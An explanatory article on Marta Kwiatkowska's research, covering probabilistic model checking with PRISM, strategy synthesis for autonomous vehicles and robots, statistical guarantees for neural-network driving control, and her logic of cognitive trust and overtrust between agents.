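# Marta Kwiatkowska on trust and verification of autonomous systems and robots

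## Kwiatkowska's robotics research and the method behind it

Marta Kwiatkowska is a computer scientist at the University of Oxford who develops methods for proving numerical statements about systems that behave partly at random, for example that a robot will reach its goal without a collision with probability at least 0.99. She worked in Kraków, Leicester and Birmingham before Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska* page. She made her name in probabilistic model checking, also called quantitative verification, which uses algorithms to compute whether a mathematical model of a system meets a requirement about probabilities, times or costs. Such algorithms had existed since the mid-1980s, but Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker noted in an early account that work on usable tools came much later. She has led the development of her tool, PRISM, since 2001. Engineers and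 scientists have applied it to wireless networks, security, healthcare and DNA computing, and have used it to find and correct flaws in real-world protocols. PRISM won the 2024 ETAPS Test-of-Time Tool Award, according to the Royal Society's *Professor Marta Kwiatkowska FRS* page.

### The Mobile Autonomy programme

Her research on the safety and trustworthiness of robots belongs to a larger Oxford programme, "Mobile Autonomy: Enabling a Pervasive Technology of the Future" (grant EP/M019918/1). The Engineer reported that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, gave it £5 million. Paul Newman of the engineering department led the programme, with Ingmar Posner, also an engineer, and the computer scientists Niki Trigoni and Kwiatkowska as co-investigators. The partners included Ricardo, Network Rail, the Fraunhofer Institute, Amey, the UK Space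 Agency, BP and Nissan.

*Mobile Autonomy*, the Oxford Robotics Institute's announcement of the programme, describes the aim of building low-cost robots that are "safe and trusted" and can work with people in large, changing environments for long periods. It covers only ground robots. Much of the work is organised around "flagships", each of which links a strand of research to a physical robot, such as a self-driving car, and to a programme of demonstrations. The Engineer described plans for personal mobility pods and for machines that inspect nuclear plants, roads and railways. Newman told the magazine that unusual events are the intrinsically difficult part of robotics because they happen so rarely. This is one reason to use mathematical models as well as testing. A month of trials may never produce the event that matters, but a model can include it from the start if someone has anticipated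 it.

Kwiatkowska's part of the programme was the theme "Safety, Trust and Integrity". The theme's goal was a framework for guaranteeing that robots meet their design objectives, including safety, trust and energy efficiency, and ultimately a way to generate correct software components directly from numerical specifications. The University of Oxford's *Mobile Autonomy Programme Grant* page gives examples of a safe robot, whose software does not crash during a parking manoeuvre, and of a trustworthy decision, in which a rescue robot can identify precisely where a victim is. Both examples concern the machine's performance rather than a person's trust in it, which Kwiatkowska addressed separately in a logic of trust she built with the computer scientist Xiaowei Huang.

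The programme's public outputs mostly concern perception and driving. The theme's page features three papers, two on estimating a robot's motion from cameras and other sensors and one on predicting how soft objects deform. The University of Oxford's case study *Oxbotica* lists the grant among three behind the driving-software company that Newman and Posner founded in 2014. The verification work is described instead in Kwiatkowska's *Research Overview*, which places two lines of work under the programme: safety verification for neural networks and the formalisation of social trust. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017), the first paper on the trust logic, acknowledges the grant. In October 2019 Kwiatkowska began a separate five-year project on deep learning, FUN2MODEL, with £2.4 million from the European Research Council.

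### How quantitative verification works

Verification starts from a model, which lists the states a system can be in and the ways it can move between them. Where chance plays a part, each possible move has a transition probability. In *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021) use the example of a robot on a small grid. If the robot chooses to go east from one square, it moves east with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4. The probabilities represent whatever the designer cannot control, such as people in the way, noisy sensors, unreliable communication or faulty hardware.

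A robot crossing a road illustrates the whole procedure, here with invented numbers. The model has three states: the robot is at the kerb, across the road, or in a collision. At each attempt, it crosses with probability 0.8, waits and returns to the kerb with probability 0.19, and collides with probability 0.01. These probabilities are the same at every attempt, and the model leaves out fading light and impatient drivers.

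Next comes the requirement. Engineers write it in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "eventually" or "never". The one that matters most for Kwiatkowska's work on trust is PCTL\*, which can also put a bound on the probability that a statement about the future comes true. In PCTL\* the requirement for the crossing reads:

P≥0.98 [ ¬collision U across ]

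The symbol ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The part in brackets is true of a possible future if the robot eventually gets across and has not collided before then. The P in front means that such futures must have a total probability of at least 0.98. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) give the full grammar in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*. It has two layers, one of formulas about single futures and one of formulas about states, which take into account all the futures that start from a given state. PCTL\* allows temporal phrases to nest inside a single P, so an engineer could also require a probability of at least 0.95 that a delivery robot will keep returning to its charging point for ever.

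The algorithm then computes x, the probability that the robot eventually crosses safely. The robot can cross safely at once, with probability 0.8, or it can wait, with probability 0.19, and face the same prospects as before. So x = 0.8 + 0.19x, which gives x = 0.8/0.81, or about 0.988. The robot meets the bound of 0.98 but would fail a bound of 0.99.

Real models may have millions of such equations, one for each state, and tools mostly solve them by value iteration, a method of repeated approximation. It starts with x set to 0 and feeds each result back into the right-hand side. For the crossing, this gives 0.8, then 0.952, then 0.981, then 0.986, approaching 0.988. Each figure is the chance of getting across within that number of attempts, so the robot has a 0.952 chance of crossing within two. Because the figures approach the answer from below, three rounds are enough to confirm the bound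 of 0.98. A low figure after a few rounds doesn't prove that the robot fails a bound of 0.99, since later rounds might raise it, so researchers have developed variants of value iteration that guarantee the accuracy of the result.

In an overview of her research, Kwiatkowska writes that model checking, unlike testing, explores every execution of the model and "amounts to a mathematical proof". The proof covers only the model, though, and the 0.01 was an input. If the true chance of a collision at each attempt is 0.02, and that of crossing is 0.79, the answer drops to 0.79/0.81, about 0.975, and the robot no longer meets even the weaker bound. One remedy that Kwiatkowska and her co-authors describe is to give the model a range for each probability and check whether the requirement holds for every value in the range. This helps if the designer is unsure of a number, but not if the model leaves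 out a hazard.

Size is the other practical limit. The time needed grows polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of robots, so ten robots with ten positions each have ten billion joint positions. In the worst case, the time needed also grows doubly exponentially with the length of the temporal formula.

### Choosing what the robot does

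So far, the robot at the kerb has had no decisions to make. Suppose it can also edge out cautiously, and each cautious attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, ends in waiting with probability 0.499 and ends in a collision with probability 0.001. If the robot always takes the cautious action, it gets across safely with probability 0.5/0.501, or about 0.998.

A strategy specifies what an agent does after each possible history. An engineer can use the same model for both verification and strategy synthesis. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define verification as checking whether the requirement holds under every strategy. With a bound of 0.99 it does not, because a robot that always takes the quick action reaches only 0.988. Strategy synthesis looks for a strategy that meets the requirement, and here the algorithm would return "always be cautious". An engineer needs verification when she does not control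 the choices, and synthesis when she is writing the controller.

Caution has a price, since the cautious robot needs about two attempts on average before the episode ends and the quick one about 1.2. Strategies may also involve chance. If the robot picks the quick action two times in three, at random, it lands between the two:

| Strategy | Crosses per attempt | Waits per attempt | Collides per attempt | Gets across safely in the end | Average number of attempts |
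|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always quick | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.988 | 1.23 |
| Always cautious | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 2.00 |
| Quick two times in three | 0.7 | 0.293 | 0.007 | 0.990 | 1.41 |

The mixed strategy just clears 0.99 and saves more than half an attempt on average. Multi-objective synthesis finds such compromises and can trace the whole curve of available trade-offs. Kwiatkowska and colleagues reproduce such a curve for a mobile robot that must balance avoiding collisions, reaching its target and saving energy. The algorithm does not determine how many collisions a saved minute is worth, so a person still has to choose a point on the curve.

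All of this assumes that the robot knows which state it is in, but often it can base its strategy only on what it has observed. In a variant of the grid example, the robot cannot tell two squares apart, and a strategy that responds only to the current observation has no chance of reaching the goal while avoiding the hazard. A strategy with some memory can succeed by sending the robot east twice, which makes it more likely to be in the right square, and then south. In effect, the robot keeps a belief, which is a probability for each place it might be. Beliefs make the mathematics much harder. For requirements with no time limit, the general problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case, and the tools return lower and upper bounds on the probability.

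### When others choose too

Suppose that after the robot commits to an action, an approaching driver either slows down or holds speed. If the driver slows down, the probabilities stay the same. If the driver holds speed, the quick action leads to crossing, waiting and collision with probabilities 0.7, 0.26 and 0.04, and the cautious action with 0.3, 0.698 and 0.002 (these figures are also invented). The designer has no reliable probability for what the driver will do, so treating the driver as another source of chance would be a mistake. The model is now a stochastic game, in which several agents choose actions and chance helps determine the next state.

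The algorithm now looks for the robot strategy with the best worst case against any driver behaviour. Against a driver who never slows down, the quick action succeeds with probability 0.7/0.74, about 0.946, and the cautious one with probability 0.3/0.302, about 0.993. The robot should therefore choose the cautious action, which guarantees a success probability of at least 0.99 whatever the driver does. It cannot guarantee 0.995, as it could when the model had no driver.

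A worst-case guarantee can be needlessly pessimistic about drivers, since most of them are not trying to hit anything. PRISM-games, the extension of PRISM for stochastic games, can therefore also compute equilibria, in which each agent pursues its own objective and none would gain by changing strategy alone. A person working with the robot can also be a player. In one example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a human operator decides whether a robot goes east or west and the robot decides how fast. One can then ask whether the operator can ensure a safe arrival with probability at least 0.6 whatever the robot does, or what the robot can ensure whatever the operator does.

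### Verification and trust

None of these calculations, including the one that gives the cautious robot 0.998, takes into account what people think of the robot. Verification concerns what a system does, while trust is a person's or a machine's estimate of what it does. When that estimate is wrong, the result is overtrust (relying on a system more than its abilities justify) or undertrust (relying on it less than they justify). Huang and Kwiatkowska attributed a fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot to the driver's overtrust. In the same period, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska argued from such accidents in *Social Trust* (2016) that better engineering alone will not secure a safe partnership between people and robots.

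The definition of trust in Kwiatkowska's papers comes from organisation theory. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, expecting the other to do something that matters to the first party, whether or not the first party can monitor or control the other. By this definition, a supervisor who will let the robot cross only while holding a stop button does not yet trust it.

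Huang and Kwiatkowska call this definition classical, but they aim to measure something slightly different, cognitive trust. This is one agent's subjective estimate that another can and will complete a given task, and it may lead the first agent to rely on the second. They take the idea from the psychological theory of Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi, who built on Mayer and colleagues. An estimate is easier to handle mathematically than a willingness because it can be a probability. However, a person's estimate and willingness don't always match. A hospital manager might accept that a robot will cross the road safely 998 times in 1,000 and still refuse to send it out with a patient's blood sample.

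## Verifying vehicles and mobile robots

The robot at the kerb had three states and two actions. Kwiatkowska's studies of vehicles apply the same kind of reasoning to street maps, simulated cameras and neural networks trained on videos of pedestrians. They differ mainly in how much of the vehicle's behaviour the designer writes as explicit rules and how much a neural network learns from data. This largely determines what kind of guarantee is possible.

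### A car plays against a village

In *Synthesis for Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (2013), Chen, Kwiatkowska and colleagues modelled a car driving through an English village as a stochastic game between the car and its environment. They took the roads from OpenStreetMap and the car's tasks from the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 competition in which driverless cars had to handle city traffic.

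Each stretch of road is a small game of its own. Chance first draws at most two hazards from three kinds, and hazards are more likely on longer roads. The environment picks one of the hazards drawn, and the car picks a reaction, which leads to an accident with a fixed probability:

| Hazard | Brake | Honk | Change lane | U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | – |
| Traffic jam | – | 0.01 | – | 0.02 |
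| Obstacle | – | – | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The journey ends after an accident or a reaction that breaks the traffic rules, such as changing lane on a single-lane road. Otherwise the car chooses its next road and the game continues.

The car must reach its destination with probability at least 0.7, avoid all accidents with probability at least 0.7, and collect an expected road-quality score of at least 6.0. A single strategy must meet all three requirements, however the environment behaves.

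In the crossing example, value iteration computed one number for each state. Here it computes the set of all score combinations that the car can guarantee from that state. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two scores, the probability of arriving without an accident and the expected road quality. One controller might achieve (0.9, 4) and another (0.8, 5), while no controller achieves (0.9, 5). Where the car chooses, it can also toss a coin between the two controllers, which gives (0.85, 4.5), so the algorithm adds all such mixtures to the set. Where the environment chooses, the algorithm keeps only the combinations that the car can guarantee after every possible choice. Where chance decides, it averages the sets, weighted by probability. The sets grow from below and the program rounds their corners down, so the car can achieve any combination inside a set even if the calculation stops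 early.

The resulting strategy has to remember the scores that the car still needs to achieve, and at each step it updates them partly at random. Without the random updates, some games of this type would require infinite memory.

The program found strategies for Charlton-on-Otmoor (43 road segments and 501 states) and Islip (125 segments and 1,527 states). When the researchers plotted the routes with hazards chosen at random, the car in Islip sometimes took roads that led away from its destination. They explain this as a compromise between the three objectives. Their definition of road quality probably contributes, since the score multiplies each road's quality by its length and adds up the results over the trip. A detour along a good road therefore raises the score, even though few passengers would want one.

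The requirement also has a more serious gap, because breaking a traffic rule does not count as an accident. An illegal lane change ends the journey before the car can crash, so the journey counts as accident-free. Only 70% of journeys have to reach their destination, and the requirement allows illegal manoeuvres in the rest. The proof can't reveal this flaw because it only checks whether the car meets the requirement.

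The model's accident probabilities are prototype values, and a real design would need statistics from real roads. The target, a 0.7 chance of avoiding an accident, is also modest. With the safest reactions, the car would fall below it only after meeting obstacles on 18 roads.

The game treats the environment as an opponent, and the guarantee holds whichever of the drawn hazards the environment picks. But it covers the worst case only among the moves the designer has written down. Those moves don't include cyclists or ice on the road, and the environment can present only one hazard per stretch of road, however long the stretch.

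In *Compositional Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives*, Basset, Kwiatkowska and Wiltsche (2017) extended the approach to requirements about long-run behaviour. They also showed how to synthesise strategies for the parts of a system separately, each on stated assumptions about the others. This makes larger systems more manageable, but the assumptions must also match reality.

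### A network at the wheel

In the village example, the car always has correct information about which hazard it is facing. A real car has to identify hazards from sensor data, usually with neural networks, whose behaviour no engineer has written down as rules. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, including Kwiatkowska, studied the extreme case of "end-to-end" control, in which a single network turns the camera image directly into a steering angle, in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019).

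They used a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights (the numbers a network learns in training) instead of one fixed value for each. One can draw many sets of weights, show each resulting network the same image and compare the steering angles. Suppose the car approaches an obstacle in the middle of the road, and half the networks steer left and half right. The average angle would steer the car straight at the obstacle, and only the spread of the angles shows that something is wrong.

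The researchers define two quantities. Decision confidence is the probability that a randomly drawn network steers within a small margin of the angle the car has chosen, and the car can estimate it while driving. Probabilistic safety is the probability that the car stays safe throughout a given scenario, and engineers estimate it beforehand by running the scenario many times in a simulator. In both cases, a formula known as a Chernoff bound gives the number of samples:

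n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

Here θ is the largest acceptable error and γ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. For an error of 0.05 and a risk of 5%, the formula requires 738 simulated drives. This number does not depend on the size of the network or the complexity of the street, so the method avoids the explosion of states that limits model checking. But it gives engineers an estimate with a margin of error instead of a proof.

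The margin of error matters a great deal for rare events. A margin of 0.05 is far too coarse to certify a car for public roads. Reducing it to 0.01 requires 18,445 drives, and establishing an accident probability to within one in a million would require about 1.8 trillion. Michelmore and colleagues point out that other sampling schemes can use fewer drives.

The experiments took place in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. All the training data came from drives at "clear noon". In one test, the car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. The team added a warning system to the car. If confidence fell below 0.7, the car slowed down and alerted the operator. Below 0.6, it braked and asked the operator to take over. A second measure of uncertainty could also slow it down. In unfamiliar conditions, the warnings raised the probability of safety from 0.00 to 0.90, with a margin of 0.05.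 In the conditions the car had trained in, its estimated safety was 1.00 and it never asked for help.

Part of this striking improvement comes from counting the car as safe when it stops and hands over to a person, and the figure of 0.90 doesn't show whether the person could have coped. The researchers acknowledge that higher thresholds make the car safer but interrupt the operator more often. They chose the thresholds after watching how uncertainty rose in simulated approaches to the obstacle, so another kind of hazard might need different ones.

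A second test, on a roundabout, shows how much an estimate depends on the conditions it covers. The team compared three ways of approximating the distribution over weights and checked whether the car stayed within set boundaries as it took the first exit. Only Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, scored perfectly in the training weather. Across other weather conditions, it scored 0.87 without rain and 0.58 with rain included. Across all weather conditions, variational inference, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to the weights, scored 0.91, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which makes no assumption about the distribution's shape, scored 0.766.

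An engineer who had tested only at noon would therefore have picked the method that failed worst in the rain, even though the statistical guarantee on her figure was correct. The guarantee limits the error from running too few simulations, but does not cover weather that nobody simulated or differences between CARLA and real roads. Michelmore and colleagues suggest using low scores to decide where to collect more training data, and they expect that retraining in all weathers would restore the perfect score. This is a sensible use of the method, though it still depends on someone thinking to test in the rain.

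### Networks that see, rules that decide

Kwiatkowska next returned to proofs, this time for systems that use a neural network only for perception and leave the decisions to explicit rules, a combination known as "neuro-symbolic". She developed this approach with Rui Yan, Gabriel Santos, Gethin Norman and David Parker, and her FUN2MODEL project funded work on it.

Value iteration as described so far handles a finite list of states, but a car can be in infinitely many positions. One could divide the space with a grid, but grid lines rarely match the irregular boundaries where a network's output changes. The alternative is to divide the space into regions defined by the network.

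This is possible because many networks compute functions made of flat pieces. In a ReLU network, the most common simple type, each unit outputs either a weighted sum of its inputs or zero, so the inputs that receive a given label form a finite number of regions with straight edges. Computing these regions from the trained network is called finding the label's pre-image.

To illustrate the procedure with invented numbers, suppose a network receives the distance d to an object in metres and computes two scores, max(0, 10 − d) for "near" and a constant 3 for "far". The network chooses the label with the higher score, which divides the infinitely many possible distances into two regions, "near" below 7 metres and "far" from 7 metres on.

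Two distances with the same label can have different labels after the car moves. If the car advances two metres per step, an object at 8 metres will be "near" after one step and an object at 12 metres will not. The algorithm therefore splits the "far" region at 9 metres, and in the next round at 11. All points in a resulting region have the same value, so the algorithm calculates it at only one point per region. It stops when another round barely changes the values.

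#### The parking game

In *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) applied this to a parking problem. Two vehicles move around a four-by-four-unit square with two parking spots. The red vehicle tries to park, and the blue one tries to crash into it and stop it from parking. Both perceive each position only as one of 16 cells, although their strategies may use the exact positions. The red vehicle scores 1,000 for reaching its spot safely and −1,000 for a crash on the way. Each step of delay multiplies a score by 0.6.

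The algorithm converged after 46 iterations, which took 3,825 seconds, just over an hour. A vehicle moves half a cell's width per step, so the algorithm split the four-by-four grid into eight by eight for each vehicle. It produced an approximately optimal strategy for every position in the square. The team also trained a small neural network for the task, with one hidden layer of ten units, and computed its regions, but the reported strategy uses a simple linear perception model with a regular grid.

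Some of the red vehicle's moves look odd. In one corner of the square, where it can't avoid a crash before it reaches its spot, it turns away to delay the crash. The penalty for a crash is 1,000 now, 600 one step later and 360 two steps later, so a delay improves the vehicle's score. Penalties are discounted in this way to ensure that the iteration converges. The designer has to use a requirement the algorithm can handle, which may differ from the one she had in mind.

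The game's definition of a crash is also a problem. The vehicles crash when the perception function places both in the same cell, so two vehicles almost touching across a cell boundary count as safe, while two in opposite corners of one cell count as a crash. If the perception is wrong, the score is wrong too, and a strategy could score well by causing perception errors.

Strategy synthesis helps expose such flaws because the algorithm follows the requirement literally. A designer who sees the vehicle driving slowly towards a crash can change the scoring. But someone has to look at the strategy, which is easy on a plot of a small square and much harder for a vehicle that has to handle thousands of situations.

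#### From parking to pedestrians

The parking game assumes that both vehicles know the full state. In *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) dropped this assumption for a single agent, which knows only its network's output and keeps a belief about the rest of the state. They synthesised approximately optimal strategies for car parking and for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, this time using trained neural networks for perception. Their method guaranteed higher scores than an established solver for a finite version of the problem, but took more computation.

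The most realistic example is a game in which one player has limited information. In *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) modelled a vehicle approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. They trained a network on a public dataset of street videos to classify the pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The vehicle knows its own speed and this label, and it can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The pedestrian knows everything, including what the vehicle believes, and can use this to step out at the worst moment. They defined a crash by the pedestrian's actual position, which avoids the parking game's problem with perceived crashes.

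When the researchers simulated a pedestrian crossing the road, in many cases they found strategies that kept the vehicle out of the crash zone. In one case the network recognised the pedestrian's intention much later, and they could not find a strategy that was always safe. This suggests to a designer that better braking rules won't be enough and that the perception needs work, but it doesn't prove that no safe strategy exists, because the search is approximate.

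The algorithm narrows the gap between a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable score, and both bounds are valid whenever it stops. In one version of the pedestrian game, never crashing would score 666.67, and after two hours the algorithm could guarantee 620.54. Starting from a less certain belief about the pedestrian's position, it could guarantee only 526.34. A perfect strategy should avoid a crash from these starting positions, so the shortfalls from 666.67 reflect how far the calculation still had to go.

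The model also leaves out part of the perception. The network receives the coordinates of a box around the pedestrian at two successive moments, but another system has to find the pedestrian in the image and draw the box. The analysis therefore covers the network's errors in predicting a pedestrian's intention, but not a camera system's failure to detect the pedestrian.

Yan and colleagues also tested how the quality of perception affects the outcome, using a pursuit game in which a robot tries to catch an evader. The pursuer uses a network to identify which of nine cells it is in. With a poorly trained network, the pursuer kept mistaking its position and choosing the wrong moves, and the evader took advantage by hiding in cells the pursuer would not visit. The network's average accuracy wouldn't show this weakness because, unlike the game, it doesn't account for errors mattering more when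 an opponent can exploit them.

These guarantees take a lot of computation. In the pursuit game, where the pursuer's network had only 14 hidden units, 15 minutes of calculation bounded the best achievable score between 5.07 and 9.18, and two hours narrowed the range to between 5.28 and 6.63. Yan and colleagues attribute much of the computing time to operations on the many-sided regions and present their method as a baseline for faster ones.

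*HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024) continues this work by computing strategies during play, using bounds calculated in advance. In its version of the pursuit game, the bounds were 5.07 and 6.07, and with the resulting strategies the pursuer can eventually catch the evader with positive probability.

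## A logic for measuring trust between agents

The vehicle in the pedestrian game keeps a belief about where the pedestrian is. In earlier work, Huang and Kwiatkowska applied the same idea to what another agent wants and intends to do, which no camera can record. Their 2017 paper presents a simplified logic of trust that covers one agent's beliefs at a time. The 2019 extension, written with Maciej Olejnik, also handles nested attitudes, such as Bob's belief about how much Alice trusts him.

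### From an informal theory to a model

Falcone and Castelfranchi's 2001 theory treats trust as a set of beliefs about a particular task. Alice may trust Bob to repair her car but not to look after her money. Competence trust is her belief that Bob can do the task, and disposition trust is her belief that he is willing to. Dependence is her belief that she needs Bob for the task (strong dependence) or would do better by relying on him (weak dependence). Falcone and Castelfranchi argued that the degree of trust follows from how certain these beliefs are, but their definitions were too informal for an algorithm to use. Other logicians later made the theory precise, but without numbers or automatic verification.

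Huang and Kwiatkowska start from a stochastic game and give each agent a mental state, which consists of goals and an intention. Goals are broad and usually stable attitudes, such as selflessness or a taste for risk, and an agent may have several that conflict. An intention is a plan the agent has committed to, and an agent can have only one at a time. Each intention corresponds to a strategy, so the mental state determines how the agent acts. Agents can also make mental moves between physical actions to change a goal or an intention.

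The model distinguishes the intentions an agent is permitted to adopt from those it might actually adopt, given its goals and what it has seen. For example, a taxi driver could take every passenger by the longest route, but an honest driver would never intend to.

Agents see each other's actions but not each other's goals or intentions. Each agent therefore has "preference functions", which are prior probabilities for another agent's goals and intentions, not a description of its own preferences. These priors may come from experience, social norms or personal leanings. If an agent knows nothing about another, the modeller can make all the options equally likely. Trust is subjective in this model because two agents with different priors can watch the same events and reach different levels of trust.

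Beliefs follow from the priors by Bayes' rule. Suppose several histories of the game look the same to agent A. Its belief in one of them, h, is

b(h) = Pr(h) / (total probability of all histories that look the same to A)

where A calculates the probabilities with its own priors. Whenever A observes something new, it drops the histories that no longer fit and rescales the rest.

### Two measures of trust

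Both trust operators average over the histories that A considers possible. For each history, they use the probability that the task gets done if B adopts a certain intention x. They differ in the choice of x:

Competence trust = Σ b(h) × max Pr(task | h, x), over the intentions x that B is permitted to adopt

Disposition trust = Σ b(h) × min Pr(task | h, x), over the intentions x that B might really adopt

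Competence trust therefore assumes that B does its best, and disposition trust assumes the worst that B's character allows. PRTL\*, the full logic, adds these operators to PCTL\*, along with operators for goals, intentions and beliefs. The formula

DT≥0.7 Alice,Bob [ Bob shares ]

means that Alice's disposition trust in Bob to share is at least 0.7. In Kwiatkowska's overview *Cognitive reasoning and trust in human-robot interactions* (2017), the typical statement is that one agent has 99% trust in another's ability or willingness to perform a task, and either agent may be a human or a robot.

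The formulas above apply to "at least" bounds. For "at most" bounds, the maximum and minimum switch places. If Bob is free to share or not, Alice's competence trust in him to share is therefore both at least 1 and at most 0, because he can make sharing certain and can also rule it out. The two bounds describe different abilities rather than a single quantity, so an engineer who wants to express "Alice does not trust Bob enough" should negate an "at least" formula.

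Dependence builds on the same quantities. In the 2019 version, Alice strongly depends on Bob if either her belief that the task will get done or her competence trust in him reaches the required level, but not both. Bob's choice of intention can then change whether that level is met. The 2017 definition used disposition trust instead of competence trust, so Bob had to be willing as well as able. Weak dependence compares what Alice expects from Bob's intentions with the best she could achieve by changing her own.

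### The trust game

Huang and Kwiatkowska illustrate the logic with a game they take from the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice withholds her money, nothing changes. If she invests it with Bob, he turns their $15 into $40 and can then either split it evenly, leaving each with $20, or keep it all. If both are purely selfish, Bob would keep it all, so Alice withholds her money and both miss the chance of $20. In experiments, most people in Alice's position are willing to invest.

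Kuipers dealt with this by changing the payoffs to represent the value of Alice's trust: Bob gains 5 if he shares and loses 20 if he keeps the money. Huang and Kwiatkowska model the trust itself. Alice is either "active" and invests with probability 0.9, or "passive" and invests with probability 0.3. Bob is either an "investor", who cares about long-term profit, or an "opportunist", who always keeps the money.

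Bob starts with a probability of 2/3 that Alice is active. When she invests, his belief rises to

(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 0.6/0.7 = 6/7

or about 0.86. If he is an investor, he shares when this belief exceeds 0.7 and otherwise keeps the money. His prior was just below the threshold, so her investment makes the difference. With a prior of 0.4, the same investment would have raised his belief only to 2/3, and even an investor would have kept everything.

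Huang and Kwiatkowska call such a rule a guard. With guards, the modeller doesn't have to list an intention for every possible history, which would be impractical if Alice and Bob played many rounds.

Alice, having invested, now wonders what Bob will do. She considers it equally likely that he is an investor or an opportunist. She also guesses that an investor would share with probability 3/4 and that an opportunist never would. This gives three different answers:

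| If Bob is | Alice's probability | Best permitted intention | Worst intention he might adopt | Alice's own guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An investor | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| An opportunist | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 1 (competence trust) | 1/2 (disposition trust) | 3/8 (belief that he will share) |

Her competence trust is 1 because nothing stops either kind of Bob from sharing. Her disposition trust is lower, at 1/2, because an opportunist won't share. An investor is certain to share after she invests, so the only uncertainty is which kind of Bob she is facing. Her belief is lower still, at 3/8, because she doesn't know the investor's rule and underestimates how likely he is to share. Huang and Kwiatkowska attribute the gap between the last two values to her inaccurate prior knowledge.

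The 2017 version also gives Alice a guard, such as investing only if her disposition trust in Bob to share is at least 0.7. With the priors in the table, that trust is 1/2, so she would keep her $10 and not learn whether he would have shared.

If they do play again and Bob's character stays the same, Alice can learn from his choice. With the same figures, one betrayal lowers her probability that he is an investor from 1/2 to 1/5. One act of sharing raises it to 1, because she assumed that opportunists never share. Few people would be that certain of a stranger after one fair deal. If she gave opportunists a 0.1 chance of sharing, her probability would rise to about 0.88 instead, so a small change in a prior can matter a good deal.

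### What Alice cannot know

The figure of 1/2 is awkward because it depends on the intentions Bob might really adopt, which Alice cannot see. Huang and Kwiatkowska point this out in a remark on the definition and describe an alternative that uses the probabilities Alice assigns to Bob's possible intentions. Her disposition trust then becomes 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0 = 3/8. They kept the original definition because the alternative gets complicated when attitudes are nested. For example, working out what Bob believes about Alice's trust would require his probabilities for her probabilities.

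The alternative has its own drawback, since in this game it makes disposition trust identical to Alice's plain belief that Bob will share. But the original is fragile because it ignores how likely each intention is. Suppose that 99 times in 100 Bob intends to share, and once he intends to keep the money. Alice's disposition trust then drops from 1/2 to 0, because the worst intention he might adopt is to keep it. Huang and Kwiatkowska advise modellers to let each agent choose its intentions with little or no randomness. This avoids the problem in a small game, but a robot with a rare fault or a person with an occasional lapse doesn't fit the advice well.

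The choice of definition matters most for overtrust. Huang and Kwiatkowska suppose that an agency has given Bob a trust value q, based on his investment record. One can then test whether Alice overtrusts him by checking the formula

DT>q Alice,Bob [ Bob is an investor ]

In the example, her disposition trust is 1/2, so she overtrusts Bob if the agency's rating is 0.4 but not if it is 0.6. This comparison makes overtrust precise enough for an algorithm to check, but the result is only as good as the agency's rating, which has to come from outside the logic.

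The formula detects Alice's mistakes about Bob's character, but a similar formula about his actions can miss her mistakes about how he will behave. A naive Alice might be sure that even an opportunist would share, and so be certain that she will get her $20. Her disposition trust in Bob to share is still 1/2, because the definition uses his real intentions instead of her guess about them. If half of all Bobs are investors, the correct figure is also 1/2, so the check finds no overtrust. Under the alternative definition, her trust would be 1 and the check would detect the overtrust. A driver who misjudges what her car will do at a junction makes the same kind of error, so the alternative seems better suited to Huang and Kwiatkowska's purpose in building the logic.

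### What an algorithm can check

Checking PRTL\* formulas is undecidable in general, even for the beliefs of one agent in a model without guards. Agents remember everything they have observed, so their beliefs can keep taking new values forever. Huang and Kwiatkowska prove this undecidability by translating a known undecidable problem into the logic. The problem is to decide, for a machine that reads a string of symbols and moves at random between its states, whether some string makes it finish in an accepting state with at least a given probability.

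They then identify three fragments of the logic for which algorithms exist. Two standard classes describe the difficulty of the problems. EXPTIME problems can be solved in time that grows exponentially with the size of the input. PSPACE problems need memory that grows only polynomially, though the known algorithms for the hardest of them take exponential time.

| Fragment | Main restrictions | Difficulty |
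|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, with a fixed depth of nested beliefs and trust | In EXPTIME, and at least as hard as any PSPACE problem |
| Single-agent | One agent's beliefs and trust, no nesting, no guards | PSPACE-complete (among the hardest PSPACE problems) |
| Almost-sure | Only complete certainty or trust, about something that stays true once it is true | Polynomial time |

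The bounded fragment excludes "eventually", "always" and "until". An engineer could check whether Alice's trust will be above 0.7 after three moves, but not whether it will ever exceed 0.7. The basic overtrust formula is in the fragment because it concerns only the present. Huang and Kwiatkowska chose this fragment as the basis for a future tool because they consider the restrictions on the other two fragments too strong to be practical.

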